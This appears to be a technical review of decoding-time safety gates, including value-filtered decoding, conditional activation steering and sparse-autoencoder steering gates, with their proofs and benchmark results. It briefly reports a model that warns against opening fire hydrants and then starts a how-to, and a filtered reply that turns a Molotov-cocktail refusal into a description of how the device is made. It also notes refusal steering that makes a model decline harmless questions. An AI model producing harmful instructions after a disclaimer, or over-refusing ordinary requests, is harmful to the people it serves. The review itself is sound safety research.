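A toxicity classifier scores the words already written, which can all be polite even as the response becomes harmful. When asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, Mistral-7B-Instruct generated a warning that tampering with them is illegal, then began a step-by-step guide "for those who are authorized". To catch such a response early, a gate has to predict whether the rest of it will be harmful.

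### Filtering candidates by predicted safety

The hydrant response comes from Einbinder and colleagues, whose value-filtered decoding uses such a prediction. In their version, the value V(s, v) is the probability that the finished response will be safe. The filter removes every candidate whose value is below a threshold c:

q(v | s) = π(v | s) / Z_c if V(s, v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z_c is the total base probability of the candidates that pass. Dividing by it keeps their relative odds unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that never pick a token below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, equal to −log Z_c. Removing 10% of the base probability gives a divergence of 0.11, and removing 90% gives 2.30.

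In the pill example, a threshold of 0.5 removes "Yes", which has a value of 0.2, and leaves "It" and "No" with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one odds as before. Exponential reweighting at λ = 10 nearly eliminates "Yes", but it makes "No" more than twice as likely as "It", although both would probably lead to an acceptable answer.

The values must be estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues train a probe, a small neural network whose input is the base model's hidden state (its activations after processing the text so far). For training data, they sampled 16 or 24 responses from the base model to each of 5,000 prompts and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label every response safe or unsafe. The probe learns to predict a response's label from the hidden state at each token.

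Decoding then works as follows:

1. The base model draws one token from its own distribution, and the probe estimates the value of the text with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at least c, the decoder accepts the token and goes on to the next step.
3. Otherwise, the base model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the decoder accepts the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, the decoder takes the candidate with the highest estimate. This is the fallback.

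The first candidate token to pass the filter is an exact sample from the filtered distribution, so the decoder doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary. Checking the first token drawn adds little work, because the base model has to process an accepted token anyway before generating the next one. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, decoding speed fell from 69 tokens per second at the most lenient setting to 45 at the strictest.

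The fallback matters most when the base model puts most of its probability on harmful tokens. Suppose the only safe token has a probability of 5%. The chance that 40 independent draws all miss it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If its probability is 1%, the chance rises to 67%. Unlike an entropy gate, the filter can detect the problem at a low-entropy step, but if every draw is harmful, it may have to accept one of them.

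Einbinder and colleagues found that, with 40 draws, the fallback rate was below 10% at every setting except the strictest one on HH-RLHF, where it was 68%. These rates appear to be shares of responses with at least one fallback. Changing the number of draws from 10 to 80 had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness.

### Guarantees with exact values

If the values are exact and some candidate always passes, filtering cannot lower the expected safety of the responses to any prompt. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backward from the last token, where a completed text gets the same score with or without the filter. One step earlier, removing the lowest-valued candidates cannot lower the average value, and the same argument applies at every step back to the prompt. It also follows that any text the filter produces has at least a probability c of ending safely.

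With exact values and unlimited draws, a filter with a floor of c = 0.1, or even 0.01, would make every response safe, unless every possible first token fell below c. A complete response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero rejects the last token of an unsafe response. After the first token, at least one candidate always passes, because the candidates' values average to the value of the current text, which has already passed.

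The real filter performs far worse than this, so most of its failures must come from errors in the estimates, and some from the limited number of draws.

### A bound on unnecessary interventions

The filter can also interfere with responses that would have been safe. This happens when the value drops below c partway through a response and would later have recovered. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

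P(value ever drops below c, given a safe response) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

The proof uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a player's wealth in a fair game. The quantity here is the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, divided by the same odds at the start. It begins at 1, is never negative, and is a martingale among responses that end safely. It measures how many times as likely the text so far is among unsafe responses as among safe ones.

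Ville's inequality limits the chance of a large win in such a game. Someone who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching £10. If the chance were higher, the player could stop at £10 and come out ahead on average, so the game wouldn't be fair.

If the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9. For the value to drop below 0.1, those odds have to rise above 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. That can happen in at most 1 in 81 safe responses, or about 1.2%. At c = 0.5, the odds only have to reach 1 to 1, a ninefold increase, so the bound is 1 in 9, or about 11%.

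If only half the responses are safe, the odds start at even. A threshold of 0.5 then requires no increase in the odds, so the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. The bound is uninformative whenever c is at least as large as p. A threshold of 0.1 would still give a bound of 11% for this prompt.

The bound covers the whole response, however long it is, so small error rates per token don't add up over hundreds of tokens.

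Over a mix of prompts, the bound in the theorem averages (1 − p)/p across safe responses. This average equals the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones, so it can hide a lot of interference with particular users. Suppose the base model always answers 90% of prompts safely and answers the other 10%, the borderline prompts, safely half the time. Then 95% of responses are safe, and at c = 0.5 the bound is about 5%. Safe answers to the borderline prompts also make up about 5% of all safe answers, so the filter could interfere with every one of them and still satisfy the bound.

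### Calibrating the threshold on safe responses

The proof assumes exact values, but the probe only estimates them. The estimates rank responses well. Given the first quarter of one safe and one unsafe response, the probe scored the safe one higher about 95% of the time. The estimates are much less accurate as probabilities, differing from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. They are also not guaranteed to behave like a fair game. They can fall below c during a safe response, and a longer response gives them more chances to do so.

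Einbinder and colleagues restore control over how often the filter interferes with safe responses. They use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold c from held-out examples and assumes nothing about the probe's accuracy. They collect safe responses that the base model wrote without guidance and record the probe's lowest estimate in each one. The filter would have interfered with a response exactly when this minimum is below c. They then choose the highest c at which the filter would have interfered with at most a permitted share α of the responses.

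For HH-RLHF, the held-out set contained about 860 safe responses. With α = 0.05, the procedure sets the threshold c at the 43rd lowest of their minimums. If a new safe response comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below c is at most 43/861, just under 5%.

This guarantee holds even if the probe's estimates have nothing to do with safety. Calibration would still limit interference with safe responses to 5%, but the filter would catch only about 5% of unsafe ones. A better probe allows a higher threshold for the same α. Like the theoretical bound, the guarantee is an average over prompts, so the filter may interfere with safe responses more often for some kinds of request.

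The calibration depends on new responses resembling the held-out ones. Suppose a developer calibrates on everyday chat at α = 0.05. Later, 20% of the safe responses are about chemistry, and the estimates fall below the threshold in 30% of those. The overall rate of unnecessary interventions would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, twice the 5% limit. Longer answers could also raise the rate, even on the same subjects, because the minimum is taken over more tokens. A new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or an updated base model would also require a new calibration.

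The measured rate of interference with safe responses closely followed α on all three datasets. The held-out responses came from the same dataset as the test prompts, so this confirms that the method works under the conditions the proof assumes. It doesn't show how quickly control of the interference rate deteriorates when those conditions fail.

### Hard filtering against exponential reweighting

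Exponential reweighting with a value floor changes the distribution only when the candidates' average value is below the floor, while the filter applies its threshold to each candidate separately. Suppose the base model has a 95% chance of choosing a token with value 0.9 and a 5% chance of choosing one with value 0.1. The average is 0.86, so reweighting with a floor of 0.5 changes nothing, and the bad token still appears 5% of the time. The filter removes that token, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.05 from the base model.

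If the probabilities are reversed, the filter changes the base model's distribution far more. It always picks the good token, which the base model would choose only 5% of the time, so the KL divergence is 3.0. Reweighting with the same floor stops when the two tokens are equally likely, at a divergence of 0.83.

Whether to filter or let the model's output stand depends on how bad an unsafe response is compared with a departure from the base model. In the pill example, filtering at c = 0.5 raises the expected value from 0.42 to 0.75, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Under the value-guidance payoff, this is better than letting the output stand only if λ is above about 2.8. Choosing c without considering λ leaves this trade-off implicit.

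Einbinder and colleagues argue that the filter is less sensitive than reweighting to errors in the estimates. They compare the most that an error of up to η in each value could change the token distribution. They measure this by total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For reweighting, the change is at most tanh(λη/2), and it can reach 0.46 with λ = 10 and η = 0.1. Errors affect the filter only if they push a token across the threshold. In the pill example with c = 0.5, errors of 0.1 have no effect.

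The filter loses this advantage when a likely token's value is close to the threshold. If c is 0.65, an error of 0.1 can remove "It", whose true value is 0.7, and leave "No" as the only option. This shifts 75% of the filtered distribution's probability to "No". With weak reweighting (λ = 0.2), the same errors could shift at most 1%. The filter is therefore more robust than strong reweighting when values are clearly high or low.

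### How much safety the filter adds

Einbinder and colleagues used three base models: instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, all of which contain many harmful requests. The table shows how the filter's results changed with α on two of the datasets, with up to 40 draws per token. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score safety and helpfulness.

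| α | HH-RLHF, unchanged | HH-RLHF, safe | HH-RLHF, helpful | BeaverTails, unchanged | BeaverTails, safe | BeaverTails, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% | – | 100% | 86% | – |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% | 69% | 86% | 56% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% | 48% | 90% | 56% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 93% | 51% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% | 15% | 95% | 47% |

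The filter barely improved safety at α = 0.05, where the guarantee of leaving safe responses alone is strongest. Clear gains began at α = 0.25 on HH-RLHF and at about 0.45 on BeaverTails. At α = 0.45, the limit on unnecessary interventions is 45%, which is not very selective, and the filter changed more than half of all responses.

At α = 0.05, the filter seems to have intervened in most of the unsafe responses without making them safe, so the lack of improvement is not mainly a detection failure. On HH-RLHF, the filter changed 17% of all responses. If 85% of the base model's responses were safe and the filter altered 5% of those, then changed safe responses make up about 4% of the total and changed unsafe responses about 13%. Only about 15% of all responses were unsafe to begin with, so the filter would have intervened in more than 80% of them. The same rough calculation gives about 75%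 for BeaverTails.

This is probably because a low threshold accepts poor replacements. At c = 0.1, for example, a token passes even if the probe estimates only a 10% chance that the response will end safely. A filter with exact values would keep rejecting tokens until the response was safe, but the probe's estimates are noisy, so a response can stay just above the threshold throughout and still end unsafely.

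Calibration doesn't limit missed interventions either, because it uses only safe responses and so can't show how many unsafe ones stay above the threshold throughout. On BeaverTails, where the probe was worst at detecting unsafe responses, its average score over the first quarter of a response identified only 53% of them at a cutoff of 0.5.

The drop in helpfulness comes partly from how helpfulness is defined. The judge is instructed to rate help with a crime as helpful and a refusal or a safe substitute as unhelpful, so any filter that stopped harmful answers would lower this score.

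### Comparison with other value-guided methods

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS (cascade reward sampling), using the same probe for all. Like the filter, CARDS rejects candidates, but less strictly. It always accepts a candidate whose value is above a threshold, and the chance of accepting one below it falls exponentially with the shortfall. In the version tested, that chance was 37% for a candidate 0.1 below the threshold and 5% for one 0.3 below. The threshold rises steadily through the response toward a target value.

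At a similar level of safety, the filter's outputs were much closer to the base model's than the other methods' outputs were. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to theirs overall, better in some cases, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

On HH-RLHF, the filter's advantage came from cases where the base model's own response was already safe. In those cases, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS reduced safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original response, while the filter caused no significant loss. When the base model's response was unsafe, the filter performed about as well as the other methods.

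Some of this advantage probably comes from how the methods draw random numbers. The filter keeps the base model's tokens until it rejects one, so a response with no rejections is identical to the original. The other three methods changed every response, but controlled decoding at its weakest setting, λ = 0.2, can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. Steering that weak is unlikely to alter every response, so the changes probably came mostly from new random draws, which would also make two unguided runs of the same model produce different text.

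Fresh draws would also distort the split results. If a prompt gets a safe answer half the time without guidance, a second unguided run will differ in safety from the first half the time. So even if guidance had no effect, a change from safe to unsafe would look like harm caused by guidance, and a change from unsafe to safe would look like a repair. A second unguided run as an extra baseline would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

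Similarity is also an imperfect substitute for quality. Einbinder and colleagues measured similarity by converting each response to a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. A response with one wrong dose could score as almost identical to the original, while a better-written answer could score lower. The separate reward model they used to rate overall quality is more informative, and it also gave the filter's responses higher scores at a given level of similarity.

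### Adding noise to the probe

Einbinder and colleagues tested the claim about robustness by adding random noise to the probe's estimates at every step and comparing the filter with controlled decoding. Across five noise levels and three datasets, the filter's responses were safe more often than controlled decoding's in 14 of the 15 settings. The table shows the share of safe responses without noise and at the highest noise level, which was twice the normal variation in the estimates over a response.

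| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The count of 14 out of 15 overstates the result. Three of the settings had no added noise, and the filter was already ahead in all three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points as noise increased, while controlled decoding lost none. The standard errors are about 2 points, so many of the gaps could also be due to chance.

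Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, where it barely uses the estimates, so noise can hardly affect it. Einbinder and colleagues chose this setting so that both methods corresponded to a similar value threshold, as their theory requires. The test therefore shows that the filter remained safer than weak reweighting, but it did not include strong reweighting, which the theory predicts will suffer most from errors.

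The reported results also cover only safety. Noise pushes more estimates below the threshold, so the filter will interfere with more safe responses unless the threshold is recalibrated. The extra interference could help explain why safety held up so well on HH-RLHF.

### The same model as teacher and judge

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled the probe's training data, selected the safe responses for calibration and judged the final results. It was also one of the base models. If it wrongly labels some kinds of answers unsafe, the probe learns to avoid them, and the change is then scored as an improvement. This problem affects the comparison between methods less, because they all used the same probe, but the size of the safety gain is uncertain.

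The judge agreed with human labels on 256 of 280 responses, or 91.4%. Einbinder and colleagues had revised its instructions by hand to improve agreement, so the figure may be too high if they used some of the same examples. The instructions count a response as unsafe if it contains any slur, even in a sentence that condemns it, or if it describes criminals' tactics in a way a reader could act on, even when the purpose is prevention. A probe trained on these labels could steer the model away from legitimate answers about hate speech or fraud, and the safety score would not measure this loss.

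In the sample response about hydrants, the filter replaced "permission" with "authorization", and the model then advised anyone who isn't a firefighter or public works official against opening hydrants without proper authorization. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filtered response offered advice on appraising and collecting jewellery, which is safe but doesn't answer the question. In three other examples, the base model's response was safe and the filtered one wasn't. In one, the user asked about Molotov cocktails, and the base model declined and suggested learning about their history. The filter rejected a token in the middle of this refusal, and the new continuation cut the refusal short and began describing how the device is made.

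## Gates that read internal activations and spend a fixed budget

Einbinder and colleagues needed many thousands of labelled responses to train a probe that predicts safety from the base model's hidden state. A steering vector allows a simpler gate. If v is a steering vector of length 1 and h is the hidden state at some layer, the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, which measures how far h extends in v's direction. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If v points toward polite text, a low projection suggests that the output is becoming less polite. The gate can then add v only at tokens where the projection is low.

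The projection and the steering both take negligible computation, so leaving a token unsteered saves almost no time. The reason to gate a steering vector is to avoid the damage that steering every token does to the text.

### One decision per prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector for the gate and another for the steering. In their method, CAST, a condition vector c detects a type of prompt and a behaviour vector v makes the model refuse:

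h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the vector projection of h onto c, and sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The function f is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. Once the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step, so a single check of the prompt can determine how the whole response is steered.

As written, the similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it is the same whether h points toward c or away from it. Lee and colleagues search for the layer and threshold that best separate their examples, and for whether the gate should open above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The gate is therefore better understood as a small fitted classifier than as a direct measurement of harm.

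To build the harm condition, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the share of prompts that three instruction-tuned models refused.

| Base model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
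| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same refusal vector increased refusals on every kind of prompt. A small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, it answered but incorrectly named the European Union as the first country.

These results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing, and the harmful test prompts came from a benchmark whose 45 categories also defined the harmful training prompts. The test had no set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the kind a gate like this is most likely to misjudge.

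Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse either hate speech or legal questions. They can also reverse the comparison so that a model refuses everything except health questions. Reversing the comparison worked better when the permitted topic was distinctive. Limiting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than limiting it to legal opinions.

Deciding once per prompt makes sense when the problem is evident from the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that generated text can also trigger the condition, but they report results by type of prompt. Once triggered, the gate stays open, so the vector keeps pushing toward refusal after the model has written the refusal. A gate that decides at each token can stop steering when steering is no longer needed.

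### A direction from a sparse autoencoder

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) studies such a gate. The steering direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a long list of features and then rebuild the state from that list. For any one token, nearly all the features are zero. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the rebuilt state, and many features correspond to something a person could name, such as profanity.

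To find a toxicity direction, they average each feature over 200 toxic texts and 200 neutral ones. They then add up the directions of the ten features most elevated in the toxic texts and scale the sum to length 1. The result is an ordinary vector, so decoding no longer requires the autoencoder.

They expect this direction to disturb unrelated qualities less than a difference between average activations would. They also cite evidence that simpler directions can work as well as those from autoencoders. Their own experiments don't settle this, because every gate they compare uses the same direction.

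### Two gates with the same budget

In these experiments, the budget p is the average share of tokens that a method may steer. Every gate steers with the same strength, so the gates differ only in which tokens they steer.

The simpler gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers a token when its projection is at or below a threshold τ:

steer if ⟨h, u⟩ ≤ τ

The vector u is the steering direction, with its sign flipped when the goal is to suppress a behaviour, so a higher projection always means the text is closer to the goal. Eshraghi and colleagues chose τ using 100 held-out examples so that the gate steers the intended share of tokens.

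CFP has no memory. A token that scores low gets the same treatment whether the text before it was on target or had been off target for a whole sentence. Closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS) adds a memory of recent tokens. At each step, it does the following:

1. It standardises the projection by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, both measured on the held-out examples. The result is the alignment ŝ.
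2. It subtracts this from a target s\* to get the error, e = s\* − ŝ.
3. It updates a leaky average of past errors, ē = (1 − β) · (previous ē) + β · e, in which older errors gradually fade.
4. It steers the token with probability p₀ + κₚ · e + κᵢ · ē, cut off at 0 and 1.

This is a form of feedback control, like a thermostat that responds to both the current temperature and how long the room has been cold. Eshraghi and colleagues set s\* = 0.75, β = 0.2, κₚ = 1.0 and κᵢ = 0.2, and adjust only p₀ to meet the budget.

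### A dip and a drift

We can compare two five-token texts, using the paper's constants and p₀ = −0.4. In the first, alignment is on target until it drops to 0 at the fifth token. In the second, alignment is 0 throughout.

| Token | Dip: error | Dip: leaky average | Dip: steering probability | Drift: error | Drift: leaky average | Drift: steering probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% |
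| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 45% |

The probability at the fifth token is −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.38 for the dip and −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.45 for the drift. CFP would make the same decision at both tokens because their projections are equal.

CLABS treats the drift differently, but only by 7 percentage points. If the drift continued, the probability would level off at 50%. If the sixth token were back on target, the leaky average would still be 0.40, but it would add only 0.08 to −0.4, so steering would stop at once. With these constants, the decision depends mostly on the current token, and memory adjusts it only slightly.

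### What the stability theorem covers

Feedback can go wrong if the controller overreacts. Steering changes the text, the altered text changes the next reading, and the system could swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS avoids this if alignment follows a linear rule:

next ŝ = φ · ŝ + (1 − φ) · b + g · m + noise

Here φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, and b is the level alignment settles at without steering. The variable m is 1 if the token was steered and 0 otherwise, and g is how much steering raises the next reading. The loop is stable if

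0 ≤ φ − g·κₚ < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g·κₚ) / β

The average error then converges to a fixed value, and its variance stays bounded. With the paper's constants, the upper limit in the second condition is at least 9, while g·κᵢ can't exceed 0.2 if the first condition holds. In effect, the only requirement is that g be no larger than φ, which means that steering one token must not move the next reading by more than the share of alignment that carries over.

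Eshraghi and colleagues report no estimates of φ or g for their models, so it isn't clear whether the requirement is met. The linear rule is also doubtful. They take the reading and add the vector at the same layer, and only later layers process the addition, so steering can affect the next reading only by changing which token the model picks. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always picks the most likely token, so a small addition usually leaves the token unchanged, while a slightly larger one can change it.

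The theorem also assumes that the steering probability never has to be cut off at 0 or 1. Since κₚ is 1, this holds only over a range of alignment about one standard deviation wide. If alignment roughly follows a bell curve and the budget is 50%, only about 38% of tokens would fall within that range, so the theorem doesn't describe what the gate does on most tokens. The cutoffs probably prevent runaway behaviour anyway.

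Memory also reduces the long-run error without eliminating it. With φ = 0.5 and g = 0.3, for example, setting κᵢ to 0.2 instead of 0 reduces the error by about 7%. This result holds only if p₀ stays the same, but p₀ was readjusted for every setting in the experiments. As Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore can't be used to predict which gate will do best at a given budget.

### Behavioural results at equal budgets

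The experiments used two pretrained models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The goals were to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic and to add fear or sadness to continuations of neutral prompts. An external classifier scored 300 continuations per setting, and the results are averages over three runs.

CFP and CLABS were compared with four other gates. One steered tokens at random, one steered when entropy was high, one steered when entropy had just risen, and one steered the tokens that the autoencoder could reconstruct most accurately. On the test prompts, the share of tokens that each of them steered was within 4 percentage points of the intended share.

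CFP and CLABS changed behaviour the most for both models and all three goals. Their advantage was largest at the smallest budgets, where their effect was two to three times that of the random and entropy gates. On the emotion goals, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of always-on steering while steering about half the tokens. The differences between gates shrank as budgets grew, because gates that steer nearly every token steer mostly the same ones.

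The comparison with random steering is good evidence that timing matters, but the comparison with entropy is less fair. The steering vector enters at the 16th layer, before the model has computed its next-token distribution, so the entropy gates have to use the previous step's entropy and end up steering the token after the uncertain one. In the pill example, uncertainty between "Yes" and "No" would trigger steering only once the answer had begun. Hu and colleagues' original gate avoids this delay because it acts on the finished probabilities.

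The experiment also held steering strength fixed, but Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) found in their earlier *A Coin Flip Per Token* that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. The random gate might therefore have done better at small budgets with stronger steering. A fairer comparison would tune the strength for each gate and budget, then compare the gates at equal fluency.

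### Fluency and instruction following

To measure side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity-reduction vector to 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. Two language-model judges compared each response with the unsteered one. A win rate of 50% means the judge had no overall preference. The table shows Gemma's results at three budgets, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Gate | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 50% | Win rate, 80% | Perplexity, 20% | Perplexity, 50% | Perplexity, 80% |
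|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.0% | 50.1% | 43.5% | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| High entropy | 58.6% | 54.0% | 47.1% | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| CFP | 53.0% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 52.5% | 56.2% | 51.0% | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Unsteered text had a perplexity of 23.0. Always-on steering raised it to 41.2 and won 43.2% of comparisons. CFP and CLABS were the only gates that both judges preferred to no steering at every budget, although their lead at the 80% budget was within the margin of error. Llama's results were similar. At the 80% budget, its perplexity was 24.6 with CLABS and 35.8 with the random gate, compared with 21.4 without steering.

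The fluency results are stronger evidence than the win rates, because neither model had been trained to follow instructions. When asked how to become an author, unsteered Gemma wrote that it didn't know how to get published and asked how someone could do it. Many of the comparisons may have been between two responses that didn't answer the question.

The budgets may also have been unequal on this test. The reported intervention rates cover the toxicity and emotion prompts but not the AlpacaEval instructions. If the researchers reused thresholds set on toxic prompts, CFP and CLABS would have steered fewer tokens in harmless text, while the random gate would have steered the same share as before. Steering harmless text less would be good for a safety gate, but the better fluency would then come partly from less steering and not only from better timing.

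Adding fear to ordinary answers was more disruptive. Gemma's win rate at the 50% budget fell to 46.9% with CFP and 44.6% with CLABS, compared with 40.7% for the random gate. With always-on steering, the answer to the question about becoming an author became a series of worries that nobody would read the book.

### How much the memory adds

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the parts of CLABS separately on reducing toxicity in Gemma's output, with a 50% budget and responses of up to 64 tokens.

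| Version | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Using the current error produced three-quarters of the improvement over a constant probability. Adding memory raised the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24, but each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs, so the evidence for a gain from memory is suggestive at best. The test also used a moderate budget, whereas Eshraghi and colleagues argue that memory should matter most when the budget is small.

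The AlpacaEval results mostly favour CFP, the simpler gate, over CLABS, which uses memory. CFP had the higher win rate in 20 of 24 comparisons across two models, three goals, three budgets and two judges. CLABS had the higher rate in three, and one was a tie. Most differences were about a point or less. CLABS had lower perplexity in all 12 settings, so its text was more predictable, but the judges didn't find it more useful.

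CFP therefore seems the better default, though CLABS is worth trying when only a small share of tokens can be steered. More importantly, using a single dot product with the current hidden state to choose when to steer works much better than choosing at random.

### Gating individual dimensions

A gate that opens at the right token can still change parts of the hidden state unrelated to the problem. *GAPS* therefore decides whether to change each dimension, or single number, of the hidden state separately. It adds two tests inside an existing token-level gate.

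The separability gate is computed once, before decoding. For each dimension, it uses the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example has a higher activation than a randomly chosen nontoxic one. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information, so the gate keeps a dimension only if its probability is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the probability must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

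With the 5,000 examples per class used for toxicity, the same rule keeps any dimension that scores outside about 0.46 to 0.54. A dimension at 0.55 would pass, which shows that it carries some information about toxicity, but it barely separates toxic from nontoxic text.

The posterior gate runs at every step. It fits one bell curve to the dimension's activations on toxic examples and another to its activations on nontoxic examples. It steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose the toxic average is 2, the nontoxic average is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. The cutoff is 1, so the gate steers a value of 1.6 and leaves 0.3 unchanged.

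The tests used instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, with 500 toxic prompts and ten continuations of each. The token-level gates were CAST, applied at each step, and DSAS, which scales the steering vector by a probe's output. For every method, the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the score here is the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

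| Method | Gemma: toxic | Qwen: toxic | Gemma: perplexity | Qwen: perplexity | Gemma: MMLU | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 16.06 | 13.43 | 0.586 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 15.88 | 14.00 | 0.570 | 0.550 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 15.70 | 14.02 | 0.569 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 15.76 | 13.80 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 16.54 | 14.07 | 0.569 | 0.538 |

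The best result for Gemma is about 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. The researchers tuned the separability threshold on this same setting, but that explains little of the gain, because toxicity stayed between 0.40% and 0.70% at all five thresholds they tried. They also chose each method's strength on the test prompts, which probably makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

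Most of the improvement comes from the posterior gate. Adding it alone to DSAS reduced toxicity to 1.26% for Gemma and 1.86% for Qwen, and Qwen's result was better than with both gates. Using both gates also helped remove specific concepts, such as "baby" or "church", from the models' text. With CAST, they reduced mentions of these concepts from 65% to 49% of the unsteered level for Gemma and from 67% to 61% for Qwen.

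The perplexity limit protects ordinary text, since Wikipedia sentences are mostly harmless. It barely measures the quality of the continuations that the gates steered away from toxicity, so a broken sentence would count as a success if the toxicity classifier rated it non-toxic.

### Varying the strength at every token

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, do away with the on-off decision. They steer every token, but with a strength of

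α · [β · m + (1 − β) · u]

Here m is a trained estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the model is about to go wrong, and u is the next-token entropy divided by its maximum possible value. With the paper's settings of β = 0.8 and α = 15, a token with m = 0.9 and u = 0.4 gets a strength of 12, while one with both at 0.1 gets 1.5.

To train the estimate, they compare a true and a false version of a sentence and mark each token that comes just before a word found only in the false version. In "Pigs can fly", the token "Pigs" gets marked because "can" leads to the falsehood. This gives the model a chance to choose a different word before it writes the wrong one. The labels are crude because harmless differences in wording also count as errors.

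Entropy has little influence in this formula. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an entropy of 1.0, Hu and colleagues' threshold for guidance, gives a u of only about 0.09, which adds less than 2% of α to the strength.

On TruthfulQA, the share of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were both truthful and informative rose from 62.0% to 87.8%. Much of that gain came from a better steering direction, which reached 83.2% when applied at the same strength at every token. With that direction, adjusting the strength raised the score to 84.1% using entropy, 86.8% using the trained estimate, and 87.8% using both, a gain of 4.6 points over constant strength.

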